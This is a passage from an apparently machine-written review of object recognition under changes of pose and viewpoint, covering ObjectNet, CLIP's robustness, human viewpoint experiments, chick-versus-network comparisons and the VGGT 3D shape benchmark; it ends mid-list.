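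After training on digits moved only horizontally or only vertically, the network also recognised most digits moved in both directions, although in this test it received the size of each movement. Extrapolation was less reliable for horizontal movement alone. When the network did not receive the distance, accuracy with the learned operator fell from about 92–94% within the training range to 71.7% at the furthest position. The network without an operator scored 28.3% there.

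Rotating a flat digit is much simpler than turning a bus, because the digit keeps the same visible shape, while a bus seen from the front gives little information about its underside. An operator for 3D objects would need an encoder that could fill in hidden parts from knowledge of similar objects. Dinh and Deny cite earlier work in which such operators imitated rotation in depth, but they don't know how many layers the encoder would need. There is also no theoretical guarantee that the encoder will place images from outside the training range where they must be for the operator to work. Nobody has yet shown that the method can recognise out-of-distribution images in large, complex datasets.

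## What did ObjectNet show, and what has training on web-scale data changed?

Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in random poses and rooms. Part of the drop came from how the photographs frame the objects, but a large gap remained after cropping. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images later did much better. The evidence suggests that this improvement came more from the training images than from any new training method.

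### Randomising pose, room and camera angle

Rendered tests control pose precisely but leave doubts about realism. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, controlled it in real photographs instead. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to photograph objects at home:

1. The worker picked an object they owned from a short list of names, without seeing an example picture.
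2. An app chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations, all at random.
3. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed the worker how to turn the object.
4. The worker lined the object up with the box on their phone screen and took the picture.

Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20°. Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, the same number as in ImageNet's test set. Many of the rejected images were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object. ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It has no matching training set, and its licence forbids training on the images, so models can't pick up quirks that training and test photographs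 share.

The random instructions break correlations that a model might otherwise use. Suppose 80% of the teapots in a training set are in kitchens and 80% of the pillows are in bedrooms. A model could label 80% of these images correctly from the room alone. If a coin toss decides which of the two rooms each object goes in, that rule is right only 50% of the time, while a rule based on the object's shape works as well as before.

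ObjectNet leaves some correlations in place. Some objects are harder to turn than others, so pose still depends partly on the kind of object. Workers also held some kinds of object in their hands more often than others. The dataset excludes anything too large, fragile or dangerous to move.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes the two datasets share, all six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% right on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary test, seven people who were asked which objects were in the scenes scored about 95%.

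To see what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues used ResNet-152's accuracy to rank the rooms, rotations and camera angles from best to worst for each class. On average, the best and worst settings differed by 15 percentage points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. The researchers concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop. But ranking the settings separately for each class would produce a gap even if the room made no difference. Each class has about 160 images, or 40 per room, so chance alone would separate the best and worst of four rooms by more than 10 points on average.

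The overall drop doesn't have this problem, but differences in cameras, lighting and individual objects may also have contributed to it.

To test whether the networks only needed to adapt to this kind of photograph, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of it. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class and to 50% with 64. When they included all 313 classes, accuracy reached only 31% with 64 images per class. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. A new style of photograph is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. But the earlier layers stayed fixed, so the experiment shows only that the features ResNet-152 had learned from ImageNet were not enough for ObjectNet.

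### How much of the drop comes from framing?

ImageNet photographs often show one object close up. Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, and only one counts as correct, so a network that names the table instead of the chair beside it is marked wrong. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused recognising an object with finding it in a scene.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes, and gave six networks only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole images. When Borji tested both whole and cropped images with the same code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, but accuracy on whole images was lower than Barbu and colleagues had reported, possibly because Borji's code processed the images differently. Accuracy on bananas rose especially sharply,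 from 27% to 70%. The networks in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also did better on Borji's cropped images.

Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, ObjectNet scores would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet scores. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), a longer version of the study, reached the same conclusion. Borji also found some wrong labels, and objects that even people would struggle to name, such as a printer in dim light. Errors on these images don't necessarily reflect a network's bias.

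Cropping removes the other objects, but it also makes the labelled object fill the picture, as objects often do in ImageNet. If much of the gain in accuracy comes from the larger size, the networks had learned to rely on close-ups, a bias that ObjectNet exposed. Shrinking each cropped object back to its original size on a plain background would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how cluttered ObjectNet is. Barbu and colleagues describe its objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, often against fairly empty backgrounds. Borji thought the scenes were more cluttered than ImageNet's but had not measured this.

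### Is ObjectNet harder for people too?

If ObjectNet's images were simply harder to see, people would find them harder too. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured an image's difficulty by how long people need to look at it to recognize the object. They took 2,500 images from each of ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering 50 classes that the datasets share, and cropped each image around its object. Online participants saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and then chose the object's name from a list of 50.

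Seven people saw each image at each duration. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of them named the object correctly. After removing faulty images, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images.

The two datasets were about equally difficult for people, and most images in both were easy. In a smaller laboratory test, 12 people named nearly every image correctly when they had 10 seconds. So people don't share the models' difficulty with ObjectNet, at least on cropped images.

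Models also did worse on images that people needed longer to recognise, and the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was wider on these images. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, whose larger versions narrowed it on both.

Minimum viewing time is a rough measure for any single image, because one person's answer can change whether most of the seven viewers were right. Many home monitors also displayed the briefest images for about twice as long as intended. These errors matter less when comparing whole datasets, since they affect ImageNet and ObjectNet alike. Cropping matters more, because it removed the clutter that Borji had blamed for part of the drop.

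The choice of poses may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding by Ollikka and colleagues that people need more time to recognise rendered objects in unusual poses. Nearly half of the rotated images in that study were ones a network had misclassified, whereas ObjectNet's poses were random and many were probably easy.

Mayo and colleagues also compared viewing time with three measures taken from a ResNet-50. When people needed longer to recognise an image, the network learned it later in training, settled on an answer in later layers, and misclassified it after smaller changes to the pixels. But the three measures together could sort images into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy, so viewing time captures something about difficulty that they don't. Unlike these measures, it also doesn't change when a new model appears.

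### How far have scores risen?

The largest improvement in these studies came with CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 72.3% on ObjectNet for a large version, ViT-L/14, which scored 76.2% on ImageNet, only 3.9 points higher. This gap is not strictly comparable with the original gap of 40 to 45 points, because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes instead of the 113 shared with ObjectNet, but the improvement is clearly large.

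A smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, also learned from 400 million images but scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 44.1% on ObjectNet, a difference of 19 points. So web-scale data alone did not close the gap, and model size mattered too.

Newer vision-language models would probably beat CLIP's 72.3% on ObjectNet, since Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on rendered objects in unusual poses in 2024. Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of how to make vision-language models harder to fool, includes it among its tests.

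### Why did scores rise?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for its success on shifted images:

- the number of training images
- which images they were
- the use of captions in training
- the use of text prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", in testing
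- the contrastive objective, which brings the codes for matching images and captions together and pushes others apart

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted tests too, so Fang and colleagues used a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − expected accuracy

The expected accuracy is that of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. A model that follows the usual trend has an effective robustness of zero.

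To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness.

They then trained a network on the kind of data CLIP uses, but with nearly all the language removed. They trained it first on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

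The other possible explanations didn't account for CLIP's robustness either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Changing the prompts had no real benefit in more than 100 trials, and contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it trained on.

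The conclusion is well supported, but the experiments used much weaker models than the best versions of CLIP. The network trained on ImageNet captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, so the experiments could have missed a benefit that appears only in stronger models. Captions also help indirectly, because they let researchers use varied web images without labelling them by hand.

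These results suggest that CLIP's inductive bias in the narrow sense, which excludes anything learned from data, is not very different from that of earlier classifiers. Its bias in the wide sense did change, because it learned from different images.

#### Removing images that resemble the test

One explanation is that a web-scale dataset contains near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* using LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. This left a huge training set that was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's was.

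They trained a new CLIP model after each removal:

| Test | Training images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Accuracy fell only slightly. The new model scored 44.8% on the sketches, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score would be expected to get about 14%. Its effective robustness was therefore still about 31 points, so near-copies can't explain most of CLIP's success.

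The experiment is less informative for ObjectNet. LAION was not much closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was, so the procedure removed only about 0.1% of the training images. The experiment also measured similarity with a CLIP model's embeddings. If those embeddings barely reflect pose, many photographs of objects in unusual poses would have stayed in the training set.

#### Removing a whole style of image

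Removing every close match to a sketch of a dog from CLIP's training data still leaves sketches of cats. CLIP might combine what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs, which would be composition rather than extrapolation to a new style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% (roughly 12 million) of the images left after the earlier removals were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

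They therefore tried to remove renditions altogether. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, setting them strictly enough that about 98% of the selected images were of the right kind. This produced one set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because some sets of renditions contained photographs.

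The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each. The photograph tests include ObjectNet.

| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When models were trained without renditions, their accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while their accuracy on photographs changed little. Replacing some of the training photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the main cause was the missing renditions rather than any other loss of variety from strict filtering. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with larger sets but did not test this.

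CLIP's success on drawings therefore came largely from training on drawings. Its success on ObjectNet must have another source, because the model trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on ObjectNet and similar tests. Web photographs may show more poses, rooms and camera angles than ImageNet does. Neither study tested this by removing photographs of objects in unusual poses or places. That would require a program that reliably distinguishes unusual poses from ordinary ones, which is harder than distinguishing photographs from drawings.

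### Photographs from different parts of the world

Training on web images helps less with shifts that those images cover poorly. Richards and colleagues tested 98 models, including versions of CLIP, on two sets of photographs that people around the world took of objects in their homes. DollarStreet has about 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions.

Across these models, accuracy improved by 51.8 points on ObjectNet, 33.5 on GeoDE and 18.9 on DollarStreet. Each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.5 more points on ObjectNet but only 0.5 on DollarStreet. Progress on ObjectNet was therefore a poor guide to progress on photographs from other countries, even though ObjectNet and DollarStreet both show household objects in real homes.

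Models generally did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The gap more than tripled between the weakest and strongest models, but this exaggerates the trend, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. The average gap was 14.5 points for ResNets, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, these gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and the two regions improved at more similar rates. It is safer to conclude only that better models did not reduce the inequality.

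Neither more training images nor larger models narrowed the gap, but more representative data did. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained transformer on part of DollarStreet:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regional gap before | Regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

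The network's existing features were evidently good enough to recognise most of these objects. Some of the improvement on DollarStreet may come from learning how that dataset uses its labels, but this can't easily explain the gains on GeoDE, which the network did not train on. Retraining the last layer had helped ResNet-152 much less on ObjectNet. The two experiments used different networks and amounts of data, but they suggest that a network may need to learn less to adapt to unfamiliar homes than to unfamiliar poses.

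## How do people and animals recognise newly learned objects from new views?

People recognise a newly learned object best from views close to those they learned, especially when they have to tell it apart from similar objects. A new view makes much less difference if the object has distinctive parts. Newly hatched chicks can recognise the first object they see from views well outside the range they grew up with. Neural networks trained on simulated images of the same surroundings pass a similar test, but in most versions of the test they get information that the chicks never had.

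In the early 1990s, psychologists used interpolation and extrapolation tests to find out how people store an object's shape. They needed novel objects because an adult may already have seen a chair from almost every angle.

### Rival theories

One theory is that the brain stores several flat views of an object and interpolates between them. Poggio and Edelman (1990), in *A network that learns to recognize three-dimensional objects*, proposed a network that works this way. It describes each view as a list of numbers, such as the positions of the object's corners in the image, and has one unit for each stored view. A unit responds most strongly to its own view and less to views that differ from it. The network adds up the responses:

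f(x) = Σ c<sub>i</sub> exp(−‖x − t<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the new view, t<sub>i</sub> is a stored view, c<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that view's unit, and σ sets how quickly the unit's response fades as the two views become less alike. The network recognises the object if f(x) is above a threshold. A view between two stored views activates both of their units, while a view beyond them activates mainly one.

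Alignment theories, such as Shimon Ullman's from 1989, assume that the brain stores a three-dimensional model instead. The brain matches a few features of the image to the model, works out how far to rotate the model, then rotates it and compares it with the image. Rotating the model might take time, but errors should be rare from any view that shows enough features.

Ullman and Ronen Basri later proposed a theory that needs no three-dimensional model. It predicts where each point of an object will appear from a weighted sum of that point's positions in a few stored views. On the circle around the object that contains the stored views, the basic version should work as well beyond those views as between them, but it should work poorly for views at right angles to that circle.

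Irving Biederman's theory describes objects as arrangements of simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and wedges. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved handle attached to its side. Turning the mug changes the image but not this description, as long as both parts stay visible. If the theory is right, people should recognise the mug equally well from all such views, and do worse only when a turn changes which parts they can see.

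### Testing the theories with wires and blobs

Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman tested these predictions in a 1992 experiment, which Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) review in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* They used computer-generated bent wires as objects. Very little of a wire is hidden in any view, so every view contains about the same amount of information. Blobs gave the same pattern of results.

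Participants learned each object from two short film clips. The clips were centred on viewpoints 75° apart on a circle around the object, and in each clip the camera swung 15° to either side so that the movement revealed the object's depth. Participants then saw still images of the object or of similar ones and pressed a button to say whether each showed the object they had learned, without getting any feedback.

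The test views lay between the two training views, beyond them on the same circle, or on a second circle at right angles to the first. In one version the training views were side by side, and in the other they were one above the other. The average error rates were:

| Test views | Training views side by side | Training views one above the other |
|---|---|---|
| Between the training views | 9.4% | 17.9% |
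| Beyond them | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| At right angles | 26.9% | 21.7% |

Alignment predicts low error rates everywhere, so it can't explain these differences unless the alignment is prone to error. Ullman and Basri's theory predicts equal error rates between and beyond the training views, but people made about twice as many errors beyond them. Their theory also doesn't explain why, in the second version, views at right angles were easier than views beyond the training range.

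View interpolation can explain both orderings if vertical changes of view count for more than horizontal ones. Suppose every test view is 37.5° from the nearest training view, σ is 40°, both weights are 1, and one vertical degree counts as 1.5 horizontal degrees. Higher values of f(x) mean better recognition. With training views side by side, f(x) is 1.29 between them, 0.66 beyond them and 0.44 at right angles. With one above the other, the values are 0.74, 0.37 and 0.66 respectively. Both orderings match people's. These figures are only illustrative, but Bülthoff and colleagues also found that the network fitted the human results better than the other theories did.

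The averages are weaker evidence that people combine several views. Views between the training views can be no more than 37.5° from the centre of a clip, while the other test views can be further away. Someone who compared each image only with the closest stored view might therefore also do best on the views in between. Comparing test views at equal distances from the training views would separate these explanations. Either way, the results count against alignment, under which distance should not affect the error rate.

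Michael Tarr's experiments on practice also support the idea that people store views of objects. People learned to name novel objects from one view, then practised with several more until they were about equally fast with all of them. Equal speed could mean that they had built a three-dimensional model or that they had stored every practised view. When Tarr then showed the objects from new views, naming took longer the further a view was from the nearest practised one. A complete three-dimensional model should have made the new views as quick to name as the practised ones.

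#### Would depth information help?

People depend on familiar views even when images convey depth. When Bülthoff and colleagues gave each eye a slightly different image, as in a 3D film, the average error rate fell from 14.0% to 8.1%, but errors still rose as objects turned away from the training views.

*Stereo Viewing Modulates Three-Dimensional Shape Processing During Object Recognition* (2017) later reported a larger benefit from 3D viewing. People recognised learned objects from untrained views 94.7% of the time with 3D viewing and 85.2% with flat images. The flat-image group did significantly worse on untrained views than on trained ones, while the 3D group did not. Accuracy with 3D viewing was so high that the test could have missed a small drop on untrained views. Even so, a theory based only on flat views probably leaves out information that people use.

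### Do distinctive parts remove the cost of rotation?

Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein replied in 1993 that bent wires were a poor test of the part-based theory. Every wire consists of similar segments, so a list of parts can't tell one from another. They argued that a new view should cost little under three conditions:

- The object divides readily into geons.
- Each object in the test has a different arrangement of geons.
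- The old and new views show the same arrangement.

In their own experiments with familiar objects, single geons and novel objects made of distinctive geons, rotation impaired recognition only slightly. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) includes a demonstration that readers can try themselves. After a quick look at one novel object, they can easily see that a second one has a different part, even if the second object has also been rotated.

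How well people recognise an object from a new view depends heavily on the kind of object. Bülthoff and colleagues describe experiments by Irvin Rock in which recognition of bent wires fell to chance after a turn of about 40°. When Martha Farah and colleagues filled in similar wires with a smooth clay surface, so that they looked like potato crisps, people recognised them much better after the same turns.

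In a 1995 reply to Biederman and Gerhardstein, Tarr and Bülthoff accepted that some recognition does not depend on viewpoint, but argued that the visual system also relies on mechanisms that do. The earlier review had already pointed out that good performance on new views can be hard to interpret. In a small set, each object may be identifiable from one distinctive feature that would not identify it among everything a person might see. Good performance on familiar objects is also ambiguous, because people may have stored many views of them.

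William Hayward and Tarr then tried to meet all three of Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions. In *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (1997), people matched and named objects that differed clearly in their parts, but they still became slower and less accurate as the difference between the learned and tested views grew. Biederman and Bar (2000) called these effects modest and argued that they arose partly because the objects' smaller part was hard to separate from the larger one in many of the poses.

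Hayward and Tarr's results are evidence against the claim that distinctive parts make an object as easy to recognise from new views as from familiar ones, but not against the weaker claim that such parts make new views less difficult. Experiments with bent wires still exaggerate how much people depend on viewpoint when telling a mug from a lamp, though they may be a better guide to how people tell similar things apart, such as two models of car.

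The debate also shows how hard it is to infer what the brain stores from how well people recognise objects. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, note Zili Liu's proposal that any theory could allow for viewpoint effects. The brain has to match the image to whatever it has stored, and some views may make this harder, even if it has stored a three-dimensional model. Tjan and Legge looked for the cause of viewpoint effects in the recognition task itself, whereas most researchers had looked in the visual system.

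Other animals show a similar mixture. Peissig, Young and colleagues (2000) found that pigeons recognised single geons from most angles but usually did best at the training view. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition* found that rats' performance also varied with the view. This could mean that rats depend mainly on learned views and become less dependent on them with training, as earlier work had found in monkeys and pigeons learning unfamiliar objects that were hard to tell apart. But viewpoint almost always has some effect on people's recognition too, so varying performance alone doesn't show which strategy an animal uses.

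### Raising chicks with a single object

Adults have watched objects turn for years, so experiments on them can't show how much visual experience is needed to recognise an object from a new view. Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything the chicks see.

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one about 8 cm long, which turned back and forth through 60°. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous object they see, so they tend to stay near it.

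In the second week, the two screens showed the familiar object and an unfamiliar one for 20 minutes every hour. The test covered 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new, and repeated each 14 times. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks did well on all 12 ranges, even when the new view of the familiar object differed more from the training images, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

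Later experiments varied what the chicks saw. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (2015), many chicks recognised an object from new views after seeing only three still images of it, 15° apart. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024), chicks grew up with one object on one background, and all of them recognised it on new backgrounds and from new views. But in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), chicks that grew up with line drawings performed at chance, even after seeing the drawings for more than 100 hours.

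Wood's chicks coped with much larger changes of view than Rock's adults did, but their task was easier. The chicks had to choose between two different objects, while the adults had to identify one bent wire among many. A chick could succeed by recognising a single distinctive part, so the result doesn't show that it had learned the object's whole three-dimensional shape.

### Training networks in the same chambers

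For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built virtual copies of Wood's chambers in a video game engine. A simulated animal moved around each chamber and recorded 80,000 small images at ten per second. The team trained vision transformers on these images without labels.

The training objective relied on the fact that images close together in time usually show the same thing. For each image, the network minimised:

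loss = −log [ (e<sup>s(t, t+1)/τ</sup> + e<sup>s(t, t+2)/τ</sup>) / Σ<sub>k≠t</sub> e<sup>s(t, k)/τ</sup> ]

Here s(t, k) is the similarity between the network's codes for images t and k, the sum covers the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The loss is small when an image's code is similar to those of the next two images and different from the rest. Successive images show neighbouring views of the object as it turns, so training with this loss tends to give those views similar codes.

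The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe to tell the two objects apart. When the probe was trained on 11 ranges of views and tested on the twelfth, all the transformers matched or beat the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the others. Convolutional networks trained with the same objective scored 7.3% higher than the transformers, possibly because their architecture is better suited to images. The two kinds of network also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

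*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks before and after training. The table gives their accuracy with a probe trained on 11 ranges, where chance is 50%. SimCLR trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
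|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The smallest network started near chance, so nearly all its success came from training. The largest did well before any training. Its architecture and the probe were enough to produce most of its score, which is inductive bias in the narrow sense.

### Is the comparison fair?

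The chambers match well, but the networks and chicks were tested differently. The probe trained on labelled images of both objects, while the chicks got no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar object before testing began. A probe trained on 11 of the 12 ranges also has to generalise much less than a chick raised with one. Networks still scored above chance when the probe trained on a single range, but even then it had labels for both objects.

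Another of the 2024 experiments shows how much the probe contributes. Pandey and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. These networks did about as well on the two objects as those trained in the virtual chambers, and several did better. A network can therefore pass this test without seeing either object before the probe is trained, whereas a chick has to know which object it grew up with.

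The team also ran a fairer test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the frozen network's codes, using only images of the familiar object from the training range. If the network recognised that object from other views, the decoder should reconstruct those views more accurately than views of the unfamiliar object. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers.

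This difference was statistically reliable but small. For the convolutional network, the reported test statistic (t = 9.0, from about 4,800 images) implies a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If reconstruction errors are roughly normal, the familiar object would have the lower error in about 57% of random pairs of images. Averaging over many images, as a chick might during a 20-minute trial, could make the difference clearer.

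The networks that learned from time also tended to succeed and fail on the same ranges of views as the chicks. All but the smallest transformer matched the chicks' average pattern about as closely as individual chicks did. This comparison tests more than overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that networks and chicks use the same method. The two objects may look more alike from some angles, which would make those views harder for almost any method.

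The amount of data each learner received is also hard to compare. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming ten per second and 12 hours of sleep a day. The networks were trained on at most 80,000 different images, 100 times each, for a total of up to 8 million presentations. Whether the networks needed less data than the chicks therefore depends on whether repeated images are counted.

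Chicks also choose where to go and what to look at, while these networks learned from a recording. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak and Lee, 2023) reports an experiment with artificial agents that controlled their own movements in the virtual chambers. The agents developed a preference for the object they grew up with, much like imprinting, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar views, whereas almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. This comparison is closer than the one with a labelled probe because the agents, like the chicks, had to act on what they had learned.

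Wood originally concluded that chicks hatch with the machinery for recognising objects from any view. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now argue that a general ability to learn from changes over time is enough. Their networks make this more plausible by showing that the chambers contain a good deal of useful information. They don't show that chicks learn the same way, since evolution may have given chicks biases that the networks lack, and spontaneous activity in the eye before hatching may also have trained their visual system.

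In a March 2026 talk, Samantha Wood (2026), another member of the team, gave the animal's body a larger role. She argued that perceptual abilities can emerge when a flexible, general-purpose network is combined with a specialised body. On this view, some of a chick's inductive bias may lie in how it moves and where it looks, which determine the images it learns from.

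## Can models compare the 3D shapes of objects they have never seen?

At least one model, VGGT, now matches people's average accuracy on a test that mixes familiar and novel objects. VGGT is a network trained to reconstruct scenes from several images. In 2024, people clearly beat every image model on an earlier version of the test. Training on several views seems to explain much of the improvement, but nobody knows how well VGGT would do without the many objects in its training data.

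A model can match two photographs of a chair by recognising a chair in both, or by matching the fabric, without comparing shapes. Objects generated by a program make these shortcuts much harder because they have no label that a model could have stored and no typical colour or texture. Bent wires and blobs served the same purpose in experiments on human vision, but newer programs make it easier to control how much two objects differ.

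### Making the objects and scoring the answers

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, used objects from ShapeGenerator, an add-on for the 3D program Blender. It builds an object as follows:

1. It starts with a simple base shape whose surface consists of flat faces.
2. It picks faces at random and pulls them outwards, again and again, to form lumps and arms.
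3. It smooths the edges.

The program can produce any number of shapes and control how similar two of them are, and the benchmark has five levels of similarity. All the generated objects are plain grey on a grey background, and the camera is angled down at them from different points on a circle. For a set of everyday objects, the camera can be anywhere on a sphere around the object. Trials become harder when the objects are more similar or the viewpoint changes more.

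In the odd-one-out task, two images show object A from different viewpoints and a third shows object B, and the person or model has to pick B. Comparing outlines may not be enough, because A can look more like B than like itself from another viewpoint.

Some trials use a variant in which the participant sees one object and chooses which of two other images shows it again. Guessing gives 33.3% in the first task and 50% in the second, so Bonnen and colleagues put both on one scale:

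normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1, or 100%. Someone who is right on 85% of odd-one-out trials scores (0.85 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 0.78. The same accuracy on trials with two options scores 0.70.

### The human lead in 2024

The benchmark has more than 2,000 sets of three images, in 25 conditions:

| Images | Conditions | Conditions with novel shapes |
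|---|---|---|
| Colour pictures of everyday objects and of greebles (invented figures from psychology experiments) | 4 | 2 |
| Grey animals, chairs, planes and faces on random backgrounds | 4 | 0 |
| Everyday objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, without surface texture | 12 | 0 |
| ShapeGenerator objects | 5 | 5 |

More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. The models processed each image separately. For each condition, a simple classifier learned from other trials to tell whether two images showed the same object, using the difference between each model's codes for them.

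People had a normalised score of 78%. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, scored 44%, and the best version of CLIP scored 33%. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, did no better than chance. Giving DINOv2 13 times as many weights raised its score by only about 11 points.

On the ShapeNet objects, MAE did best when the two views of A were nearly the same or nearly opposite. An object's outline from behind is roughly a mirror image of its outline from the front, so MAE may have relied on outlines rather than 3D shape.

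People took longer on the trials that DINOv2 got wrong. Bonnen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second did only about as well as models. Ollikka and colleagues found something similar for objects in unusual poses. The results suggest that people's advantage over models depends on having time to look from one image to another.

### A model trained on several views

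*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights, which receives between 2 and 24 images of one scene. For each image, the network predicts where the camera was, how far away every pixel is and where it lies in 3D space. It also learns to track points from one image to another. A copy of DINOv2 first turns each image into codes for small patches. The network then alternates between layers that compare patches within one image and layers that compare patches across all the images.

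VGGT also outputs a confidence value for the depth of each pixel. Leaving out some terms, the training loss for one pixel is

loss = c × e − α log c

Here e is the error in the predicted depth, c is the confidence and α is a constant. A low c reduces the error's contribution to the loss, but the second term penalises low confidence. The loss is smallest at c = α/e, so training encourages high confidence where the error is likely to be small.

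Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used this confidence to choose the odd one out, without training VGGT or a classifier on the task:

1. They gave VGGT the three possible pairs of images, one pair at a time.
2. They averaged the confidence over each pair's pixels.
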